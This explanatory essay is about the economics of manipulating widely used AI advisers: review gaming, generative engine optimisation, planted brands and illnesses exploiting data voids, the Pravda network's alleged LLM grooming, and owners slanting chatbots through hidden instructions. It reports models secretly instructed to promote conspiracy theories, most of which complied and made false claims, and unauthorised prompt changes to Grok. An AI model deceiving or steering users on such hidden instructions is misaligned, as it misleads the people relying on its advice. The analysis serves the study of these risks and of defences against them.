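Suppose a mattress company earns £100 on each sale, and an adviser's recommendation leads one in every hundred people who see it to buy a mattress. Influencing an adviser costs the company £5,000. If the adviser has 1,000 clients, the recommendation brings in only £1,000, so it isn't worth paying for. If the adviser is an AI that a million people ask, the recommendation brings in £1 million. Reaching those million people through a thousand separate advisers would cost £5 million.

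The gain from manipulating an AI's answer grows with the number of people who follow it, while the cost depends mostly on how hard the AI is to influence. That cost can be low. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) cites experiments on manipulating AI rankings that cost between $15 and $450 in computing.

### How gaming makes evidence less informative

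*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models people who differ in what they would do if nobody were judging them and in their gaming ability, meaning how easily they can improve on that behaviour for show. As the stakes rise, their behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about what the observer wants to know. A companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), examines how much weight an observer should then give to that behaviour.

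Take an AI that rates hotels by their online reviews. Each hotel can inflate its reviews, and does so more if the AI relies on them more:

review score = true quality + w × m × gaming ability.

Here w is the weight the AI gives to reviews and m measures how much a better rating is worth to a hotel. The AI can subtract the average inflation, but it doesn't know how much any particular hotel has added. If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the expected squared error of the AI's ratings is

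(1 − w)² + m²w⁴.

The first term comes from ignoring some of the real differences between hotels, and the second comes from the gaming that gets through. The table uses m = 1.

| Weight on reviews | Share of the variation in reviews that reflects quality | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

Before hotels try to influence the AI, reviews are accurate, so the AI should give them a weight of 1. If it keeps that weight once hotels start trying to influence it, its ratings are no better than giving every hotel the same score. Its developer might then re-estimate how well reviews predict quality, lower the weight, and repeat this until the weight settles at 0.68, which is exactly the weight the reviews then justify.

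The ratings would be more accurate with a weight of 0.59. Relying on reviews slightly less than their accuracy justifies does little direct harm, and it gives every hotel less reason to inflate them. But the developer has to stick to the lower weight, because it makes reviews more reliable, and a weight of 0.74 would then seem justified.

A larger audience makes the problem worse. If twice as many people follow the AI, a good rating is worth twice as much, so m rises to 2. The weight then settles at 0.50 and the expected squared error rises from 0.32 to 0.50. Even the best weight, now 0.42, gives an error of 0.46. Each new user makes the ratings slightly less accurate for everyone else, which is another externality of deference.

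If a dominant AI relies less on reviews, hotels have less reason to game them. A small AI with many rivals can't reduce gaming this way, because hotels would go on inflating their reviews for the others. In this respect, a single shared adviser is better than many competing ones.

The model assumes that gaming produces nothing useful. If hotels respond by fixing their rooms or describing them more accurately, giving less weight to the evidence also discourages improvements that users want.

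### When nobody is fooled

In this model, gaming misleads the AI only because hotels differ in how well they do it. If all hotels inflated their reviews by the same amount, the AI could subtract that amount and rate them correctly, but the hotels would still have to pay for the inflation. Economists call this signal jamming.

Suppose each extra star in an AI's rating is worth £2,000 to a hotel, and adding b stars of fake praise costs £2,000 × b². Each hotel then does best by adding half a star, which costs £500. The AI corrects for this by subtracting half a star from every hotel, so none of them gains. But a hotel that stopped would save £500 and lose £1,000, because the AI would still subtract half a star from its honest score. A hundred hotels would therefore spend £50,000 in total and end up with the same ratings as if none had faked any praise.

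The same logic appears in economic models of careers. Rodina describes an employee who works harder to seem more able, although employers already allow for the extra effort. Unlike fake praise, which is pure waste, that effort at least gets some work done.

### Why rival sellers keep manipulating

Hu models two sellers of identical products who can each try to manipulate an AI's recommendation. Say they share a market worth £100,000. An attempt costs £5,000 and works half the time. If only one attempt works, that seller takes the whole market. If both work, the AI's answers get worse and the market shrinks by a fifth. Each seller's expected profit is then:

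| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller holds back | £50,000 | £25,000 |
| Seller manipulates | £70,000 | £42,500 |

Each seller earns more by manipulating, whatever the other does, so both do it and end up with £42,500 instead of £50,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

Sellers who compete for years may hold back for fear of retaliation. In this example, the threat is enough if they value next period's profit at least 73% as much as this period's. But Hu assumes each seller can see what the other has done. Real sellers see only the AI's answers and have to guess whether a rival has cheated, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

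Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing products. They found that each product's owner had a reason to manipulate the answer, but when many did, the AI ranked all the products lower.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested three commercial models with ten skincare products that had identical specifications, one from a well-known brand and nine from fictional brands. Some of the fictional brands' descriptions included fabricated clinical evidence.

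| Fictional brands with fabricated evidence | Recommendations for the known brand | For each brand with fabricated evidence | For each other fictional brand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | none to count | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | none to count |

The first fictional brand to make such claims gains enormously, but the gain almost disappears when they all do, because the models go back to recommending the well-known brand. Chu and Hou call this a prisoner's dilemma, but the fictional brands end up with 0.7% each instead of nothing, so they are worse off only if the claims cost more than that share is worth. The results show more clearly that a brand that abstains while others make the claims becomes invisible in the models' recommendations.

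The effect was so large partly because the products were otherwise identical. When Chu and Hou gave a fictional brand a higher rating instead of fabricated evidence, it won half the time with an advantage of less than a tenth of a star. They estimate that the fabricated evidence had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars, so it could make a model prefer a slightly worse product, but probably not a much worse one. The version with the boldest claims won nearly every time with Gemini 3 Flash, while Claude Sonnet mostly rejected it.

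### Invented products and illnesses

In the summer of 2026, the marketer Deana Burke invented a deodorant brand to see whether AI systems would recommend it. She spent $11.25 on a web address and posted no fake reviews, according to *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf*. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) reports that three weeks later ChatGPT was recommending the product, in some cases ahead of brands in clinical trials.

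The result was narrower than the headlines suggest. MediaPost says that other models recommended the deodorant too, but Dataiads, which sells services in this field, reports that Claude and Gemini never named it. ChatGPT named the deodorant in all four answers to two very specific questions. On 13 broader questions, an established brand remained dominant.

Other tests have produced similar results. The Swedish medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented an eye condition called bixonimania, and Smithsonian Magazine reports that chatbots began describing it as real. In Daily Maverick, the marketer Felix Norton writes that he jokingly called himself South Africa's leading expert in his field on LinkedIn, and that three days later Google's AI Overviews repeated this as fact and cited his post.

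In each case, the AI was answering a question that almost nobody else had written about. Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. A new brand can dominate an answer about an unusual combination of ingredients much more easily than the answer to "what is the best deodorant?"

Simulations can make manipulation look easier than it is, because they often test how an AI treats a false page without testing whether it would find the page. ConsumerAffairs describes a test that put a fabricated company next to five real ones in simulated search results. Six of nine models recommended it in at least 94% of runs. 404 Media reports that adding promotional sentences to Reddit comments changed AI answers too, but those researchers also avoided posting anything on the live web, for ethical reasons.

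### Generative engine optimisation

Companies now pay specialists to make AI systems more likely to cite or recommend them, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of this work is honest, such as writing clearer pages. Chu and Hou cite an early study, published by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2024, that reported gains of up to 40% in visibility, a measure of how prominently an AI's answer uses a page.

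A later study, *C-SEO Bench* (2025), tested optimisation methods on question answering and product recommendations and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page higher among the documents the model reads worked much better than rewriting it. Gains also shrank as more sites adopted the same methods, as expected in a prisoner's dilemma.

*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 90 days of AI answers in two markets. Pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions got more citations. Among pages on the same website, commonly recommended generative engine optimisation (GEO) practices made no visible difference to citations. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own searches had returned. This evidence is mostly observational, so it can't rule out that some practices help a little.

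*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) tested whether rewriting web pages made ChatGPT's web search cite them. The researchers took pages that ChatGPT had found but not cited, rewrote them, and told ChatGPT to fetch them. It cited the rewritten pages 48% of the time, but it also cited the unchanged originals 39% of the time when told to fetch those. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling ChatGPT to read the page.

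The early and late results are partly compatible, because rewriting a page can matter more once the model has been given it. Some of the large gains may also be unreliable. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) notes that some studies used language models both to write the improved pages and to judge the results, or simulated the search engine.

### The Pravda network

The best-known case of alleged political manipulation involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites unconnected with the newspaper. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), published by the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reports that the network produced 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots, which repeated the network's false claims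 33% of the time. They concluded that the network was publishing more for AI systems than for human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) report much lower rates from their own test in April 2025. In that test, 5% of answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. The table's description of NewsGuard's method comes from UNITED24 Media.

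| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| False claims tested | 15 | 13 |
| How they asked | Neutrally, with a leading question, and as someone trying to spread the claim | As a yes-or-no question, with a request for sources |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the claim | 33% | 5% |

The two percentages measure different things. NewsGuard included questions from users who wanted a false story, while Alyukov and colleagues asked only whether a claim was true. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation, and that it did not publish its full list of prompts or its scoring rules. Without the full prompts and rules, nobody can work out how much of the gap each difference explains.

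Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain most of the Pravda citations. They found none in 96 answers about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. They found 14 in 160 answers to questions taken from NewsGuard, and 20 in 160 answers about obscure details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Only four of those 34 citations supported the false claim. About a third of the others presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves.

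This is good evidence that chatbots seldom relied on the network when better sources were available. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if it doesn't choose them carefully. Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure stories, whereas this one republishes almost everything. Lawfare argues that both mechanisms are at work. The Decoder found that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which could mean either that the network writes for machines or that it has failed to attract people.

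Counting citations can also miss some of the network's influence. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers in the Alyukov test but never cited a Pravda site. Those errors could have come from its training data, other websites or hallucination. False claims can reach an AI indirectly too. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had used Pravda sites as sources.

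Both tests used models from early 2025 and questions chosen to target known false claims. The share of ordinary answers that contain these claims must therefore be far lower than either 33% or 5%.

### Defences and how manipulators adapt

An AI can give less weight to sources that are easy to fake, such as anonymous reviews, and more to those that are hard to fake, such as official test results. But this puts some honest newcomers at a disadvantage. A small company with a good product may have only its own website and a few reviews, so the AI would recommend well-known brands instead.

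Checking provenance, or where a claim came from, helps an AI avoid a different mistake, counting copies of a claim as independent evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each web page on the subject is right 70% of the time. If ten pages independently support the claim, the odds that it is true are almost 4,800 to 1. If all ten copied the same press release, the odds are only 7 to 3. An AI that misses the copying will be far too confident. Manipulators can respond by having a language model reword the claim for each site and by hiding who owns the sites, so matching text alone won't reveal the common source.

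Detection works best against hidden instructions and obvious spam, and is harder to apply to fabricated evidence that reads like ordinary advertising. Chu and Hou suggest that platforms check advertising claims against the studies they mention, require sites to disclose optimisation, and reserve some recommendations for products that haven't been optimised. Checking claims addresses the falsehood most directly, but someone has to do it for every product.

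Punishing manipulation may not be enough to improve an AI's answers, because it gives websites no reason to add anything useful. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026) proposes a system that also rewards pages for facts supported by sources. In simulations, sites made more substantial improvements and the AI gave better answers. The simulations covered a single platform, and the system depends on sources that manipulators can't easily fake.

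Manipulators can test their work by asking the AI, and a shared AI makes this easier because one test shows roughly what millions of people will see. But tactics that work on one version of the AI may not work on the next. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) found that the signals associated with citation differed between two ChatGPT versions. Frequent updates therefore make manipulation harder, though honest publishers have to adapt too.

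Publishers' competition for an AI's citations may never settle down. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models an AI that builds its answer partly from publishers' pages and then cites the pages closest to that answer. When one publisher edits a page, the answer changes, which gives the others a new target. If the AI cites only the closest page, a tiny edit can win a publisher the only citation, and publishers may keep rewriting forever. Certain simpler rules for dividing citations make the process settle, but in simulations these rules sometimes left publishers and users worse off overall.

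A defence that makes manipulation less effective can also make it more common. In Hu's model, suppose an attempt costs 1% of the market, two successful attempts destroy half the market's value, and sellers value next period's profit at 80% of this period's. If attempts work half the time, both sellers hold back because they would lose too much if both manipulated. If a defence cuts the success rate to 25%, they would lose less, so both start manipulating. The defence stops them again only if it cuts the rate below about 14%. This problem arises only where sellers were already holding back, which is unlikely in a market with hundreds of them.

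To address data voids, Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines warn users and connected AI systems when a topic has few reliable sources. They also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance. Nobody can do this for every obscure claim, and news organisations have less money to try because of the loss of readers and income described in the previous section. Warnings cost much less. An AI that told users it had found only the manufacturer's own website would have done little to promote Burke's deodorant.

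## The owner's incentive to slant the advice, and whether competing AIs correct it

A mattress company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products has to plant reviews or rewrite web pages, and the attempt may fail. The chatbot's owner can get the same result by adding a sentence to the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which takes almost no effort and affects every user at once. The main risk for the owner is that users notice the slant and stop following the advice. But even users who know exactly how an adviser slants its answers may have good reason to keep following them.

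### How much slant an informed user will accept

Suppose the AI's owner earns a commission on a mattress that suits 30% of the people who ask about it. A user can't tell whether it suits her, and she buys it only if the chance that it does is at least 50%. Without advice, nobody buys it. If the AI recommends the mattress only to people it suits, 30 users in 100 buy it.

The owner can double those sales by having the AI recommend the mattress to all 30 people it suits and to 30 of the other 70. A recommendation is then right half the time, which is just often enough for users to follow it, so all 60 buy.

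This is a version of an example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In that example, a prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60% of all defendants.

In this kind of example, the share of people the owner can persuade is

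(chance that the product suits them) / (chance they insist on before buying).

Here that is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If buying a bad mattress were a worse mistake and users insisted on a 75% chance that it would suit them, the share would fall to 40%. If users already thought the mattress likely enough to suit them, the owner would do best to tell them nothing, since they would all buy it anyway.

On average, the slanted advice leaves users no better off than no advice. With no advice, nobody buys, which is the right choice for 70 in 100 users. With the slanted advice, 30 rightly buy and 40 rightly don't, so the total is still 70. Honest advice would have led all 100 to the right choice.

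Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the audience knows how the sender produces his evidence and that he can't hide the result. But users seldom know how often an AI recommends each product. If they took every recommendation as honest, the owner could recommend the mattress to everyone, at least until complaints spread. The 60% is therefore what an owner can achieve with fully informed users, and less informed users are easier to exploit.

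Giving everyone the same answer offers some protection against slanted advice. Suppose half the users follow a recommendation only if they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, and the other half require 75%. If the owner could tell the groups apart and answer each separately, it could persuade 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 50% overall. With a single answer, the owner can persuade at most 40% overall, by satisfying the stricter group. Personalised answers reduce shared errors, but they also let an owner slant each answer as far as that user will accept.

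### Steering people who watch each other

An owner can have more influence if users also learn from one another's choices. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a "planner" to the standard cascade model. The planner, which could be an AI, decides how accurate each person's private signal is. It can't lie or withhold results, it knows no more than the public, and everyone can see how accurate each signal is.

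Suppose the homeowners decide in turn whether to buy a heat pump, and an AI gives each of them a private report that is right 70% of the time. The first homeowner buys, so the others put the chance that the heat pump is good at 70%. If the second homeowner's report is unfavourable, her evidence is evenly balanced, and in this model she follows her own report.

An owner who wants sales can prevent this by lowering the accuracy of the report the buyer receives to 69%. Even after an unfavourable report, the chance that the heat pump is good is then 51%, so she buys either way. Everyone after her also buys, as long as the reports stay at that accuracy. If the owner does this whenever opinion reaches 70% and otherwise leaves the reports alone, the chance that everyone ends up buying the heat pump when it is bad rises from 16% to 38%.

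A biased planner's best strategy depends on public opinion. When opinion is close to settling against the product, the planner may pay for more accurate signals, because only strong evidence could still change people's minds. The planner may instead make signals less accurate when opinion leans only slightly against the product, since accurate ones would probably count against it.

Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the planner and a series of car buyers. When the car was bad, a biased planner reduced the buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%. The simulated buyers reacted too strongly to reports that contradicted their earlier beliefs, which made them harder to lock into a herd than the theory assumes. The study has no data from human buyers, so these percentages are weak evidence of how far an AI could steer people.

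### Slant among people who sell advice

An adviser can have a reason to slant its advice even if it doesn't care what people choose. *Creating Controversy in Proxy Voting Advice* (Malenko, Malenko and Spatt, 2021) models a firm that sells detailed reports to shareholders while its short voting recommendations become public. The firm earns most if the reports are accurate and the recommendations are slanted against whichever option is more likely to be right.

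Suppose 80% of the people nominated as company directors are good. Without recommendations, shareholders who haven't read the reports approve everyone, so no vote is close and there is little reason to buy a report. Fully accurate public recommendations would also leave no reason to buy one. So the firm selling the reports recommends against all 20 bad nominees in every 100, and against 20 of the 80 good ones. A negative recommendation is then right half the time. Shareholders who see only that recommendation are unsure and split their votes, which makes the result close, and a shareholder whose vote might decide it will pay more for the report.

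Even with this slant, the recommendations can help, because uninformed shareholders would otherwise approve every bad nominee. Malenko and colleagues warn that banning the recommendations could make votes worse.

The argument for slanting free advice depends on people voting together, so it doesn't carry over to an AI company that gives away short answers and sells longer research to people making private choices. For someone making a private choice with the same odds, a full report adds 20 percentage points of accuracy if she has no free advice. If she has the slanted free advice, the report adds 50 points in the 40% of cases where that advice is negative and nothing in the rest. That also averages 20 points, so the seller would gain nothing on average from the slant.

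The firm in that model has no competitors. *Shareholder Democracy and the Market for Voting Advice* (Câmara, Matsusaka and Shu, 2025) studies several sellers whose customers want different things. Some investors care only about financial returns, while others also care about social goals such as lower carbon emissions. Each seller tailors its advice to the average preference of its own customers, giving more weight to those who care most about their voting record. Câmara and colleagues argue that socially responsible funds care especially about their record because they advertise how they vote, so the advice leans toward their preferences.

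Competition leads sellers to tailor their advice to different groups, which can leave people in the middle with worse advice. Suppose 35% of investors give social goals a weight of 0, 30% give them a weight of 0.5, and 35% give them a weight of 1, and all care equally about their votes. A single seller would choose a weight of 0.5, which is what the middle group wants. With two sellers, one might serve only the investors at one end and choose a weight of 1. The other would serve everyone else, including the middle group, and choose their average, 0.23.

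The middle group's votes decide the result whenever the two ends disagree, so elections would now follow advice that suits the middle group less well than before. A third seller would solve the problem, because each group could then have its own seller. Competition can therefore do harm when there are a few sellers, even though it produces fully informed votes when there are enough to serve every type of customer.

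AI companies' advice could similarly come to slant in different directions, as it did for the models trained on Democratic and Republican feedback. Such slant would be harder for competition to remove because each group would get the advice it prefers.

### Whether AI can argue a false case as well as a true one

An owner would have less power to mislead people if false claims were much less persuasive than true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and about nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants then discussed their theory with a model secretly instructed to argue for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

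| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | Share of claims rated false when arguing for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Standard GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
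| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

The accuracy instruction cut the effect of the false case by more than half and barely changed the effect of the true one. This was partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in 15% of conversations, often because setting out the facts led it to argue against the theory instead. When it did argue for the theory, it raised belief 64% as much as it did without the instruction. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out context, which fact-checking each claim would not catch.

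A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to mislead. When told to argue for a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three recent models generally followed the instruction.

The results also show some limits on what a misleading AI can do. In the first two experiments, belief fell below where it had started after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Arguing for a theory increased people's willingness to post in its favour much less than arguing against it increased their willingness to post against it. But the corrections came immediately, and an owner who wanted to mislead people would not provide them.

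It is unclear whether users would trust an AI less for misleading them. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose more among people who had heard the case for the theory than among those who had heard the case against it. Pooling all four experiments gave the opposite result. People who already trusted AI changed their minds more easily in both directions, while frequent users were harder to persuade.

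### When owners and staff change the instructions

Costello and colleagues changed what the models argued by changing their instructions, which a chatbot's owner can also do. In 2025, several changes of this kind affected Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee acting without approval, and the company removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and promised to publish Grok's instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler after another update, which xAI said had been active for 16 hours.

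These incidents show that one change can alter a chatbot's answers for a very large audience within hours, though they don't show that xAI's owner ordered a slant. Users noticed the May and July changes quickly because the answers were so strange. A slight preference for one bank or one party would be much harder to spot, since no single answer would look wrong.

Advertising gives owners a more ordinary reason to slant advice. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and said the ads would not influence its answers. A user can't check such a promise from her own conversations, because that would require asking the same questions many times and comparing how often the answers favour advertisers.

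Developers' published rules also address the problem. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, said the assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks for even-handedness on political topics. It adds that nudging people toward Claude's views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, because Claude talks to so many people.

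Outsiders can test the models against such rules, but the company that writes the rules can also change them, and models don't always follow them. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

### When rival slants cancel out

Competition might protect users even if every owner wants to slant the advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove that several AIs with different slants can serve a user almost as well as one that shares her goals exactly. The main condition is that some weighted average of the owners' goals is close to the user's.

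One of their examples is a doctor who uses AIs owned by drug companies. Suppose there are three companies and each patient needs one of their three drugs. Each company's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its own drug. The average of the three payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.1 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so the slants cancel even though each AI alone is badly biased.

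Suppose the doctor tests all three AIs and then uses only the one that gives her patients the best results. If even the best AI pushes its owner's drug, and patients lose 0.05 of benefit on average as a result, any of the companies could win the doctor over by offering honest advice. The switch would raise the three companies' combined payoff by 0.15, because each company values the patients' gain of 0.05 and the bonuses only move from one company to another. At least one company would therefore gain by switching, so the slanted advice is not an equilibrium.

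If the weighted average differs from the user's goals by at most ε, after allowing for a constant such as the 0.1, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned AI. Suppose the third company has no AI. The average of the other two companies' payoffs then includes a bonus of 0.15 for prescribing either of their drugs. The smallest ε is 0.075, so the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.15. Neither company has to recommend the third company's drug unless it is better by more than 0.15.

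The slants also have to point in different directions. If every AI company earned more when users chatted for longer, no weighted average of their goals would remove that shared interest. The companies must also care at least a little about the user's welfare, or cancelling their slants would leave nothing that serves the user. And the user must know how good each AI's advice is. A hospital may be able to measure this, but a borrower can't if it takes five years to find out whether a mortgage forecast was right.

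In another version, the user consults all the AIs before each decision. The guarantee then needs further assumptions, for example that a single well-aligned AI could tell her everything she needs to know to make the best choice.

To test whether a weighted average can come close to a person's goals, Collina and colleagues created 100 versions of an AI film critic by varying its instructions. The best weighted average of their ratings matched average human ratings with about 71% less squared error than the best single version. An equal-weight average did worse than the best single version. The proof assumes only that suitable weights exist, so the doctor never has to know them. But someone who averages several answers to remove slant does need good weights, and equal ones may not work.

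Competition of this kind can make advice honest, but everyone who uses the winning AI still shares its mistakes.

### How many advisers several AIs are worth

Using several AIs spreads the risk only if they make different mistakes. If n advisers are equally accurate and any two of them have errors with a correlation of c, the average of their answers is as accurate as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

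independent advisers. With c = 0.6, five AIs count as about 1.5. Adding more helps less and less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c.

| Correlation of errors | 2 AIs | 5 AIs | 20 AIs | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Opposite slants can make the correlation between AI advisers negative, and a few of them are then as useful as a larger number of independent advisers. Two AIs with a correlation of −0.5 would count as four independent ones. But measured correlations between models are mostly positive and quite high.

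In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example whether the second followed from the first. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. By the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges.

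Question difficulty explained only a small part of the shared errors. But some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the people disagreed too. Judging sentences is also quite different from giving advice, so the exact correlation may not carry over.

Larger panels hardly help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used questions from the same collection and found that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2. The figure was 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how closely the panel reproduced the full spread of human answers. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of models and prompts counted as about 2.6. The average correlation between combinations was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so changing families helps somewhat more than rewording the question.

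Better models may not solve the problem, because although they make fewer mistakes, those mistakes may be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The rate was higher for more accurate models.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. They then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the rate expected by chance. The pairs with the most similar texts scored 0.167, and the least similar scored 0.086. When pairs were instead compared by how similar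 their texts were in meaning, the scores barely differed (0.141 against 0.139). Two chatbots can therefore give answers that seem quite different and still share many of their mistakes.

Li and colleagues also found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel. When they replaced at most two of the top five or seven models with less accurate ones that made different mistakes, their measure of the panel's diversity rose by 25% to 56%, but the panel's accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding the right replacements also required a set of questions with known answers, which someone asking for advice doesn't have.

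### What agreement and disagreement tell the user

Someone who asks several AIs sees only whether they agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, September 2026) calculates how often independent advisers would visibly split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the user sees a split 61% of the time.

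If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split becomes more likely than a correct majority once there are enough advisers. That takes 14 advisers who are right 70% of the time, or 6 who are right 60% of the time. Someone who takes disagreement as a sign that the AIs have failed will therefore often reject a correct majority. But a narrow split still warrants some caution. With 14 advisers who are right 70% of the time, an 8 to 6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for majorities overall. Sasahara and colleagues have not tested how people react to such splits.

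Correlated errors cause the opposite problem by making agreement among AIs look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose five AIs are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 99.9% of the time. Now suppose that on 60% of questions all five rely on the same source and give the same answer, while on the rest they answer independently. The correlation between any two AIs' errors is then 0.6, and a unanimous answer is right 84% of the time, only slightly more often than a single AI's answer.

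Kohli's nine models show the same effect. They all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. Users may not be able to spot these errors from the models' confidence either. In a small test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic were all wrong on 6 of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently when asked again.
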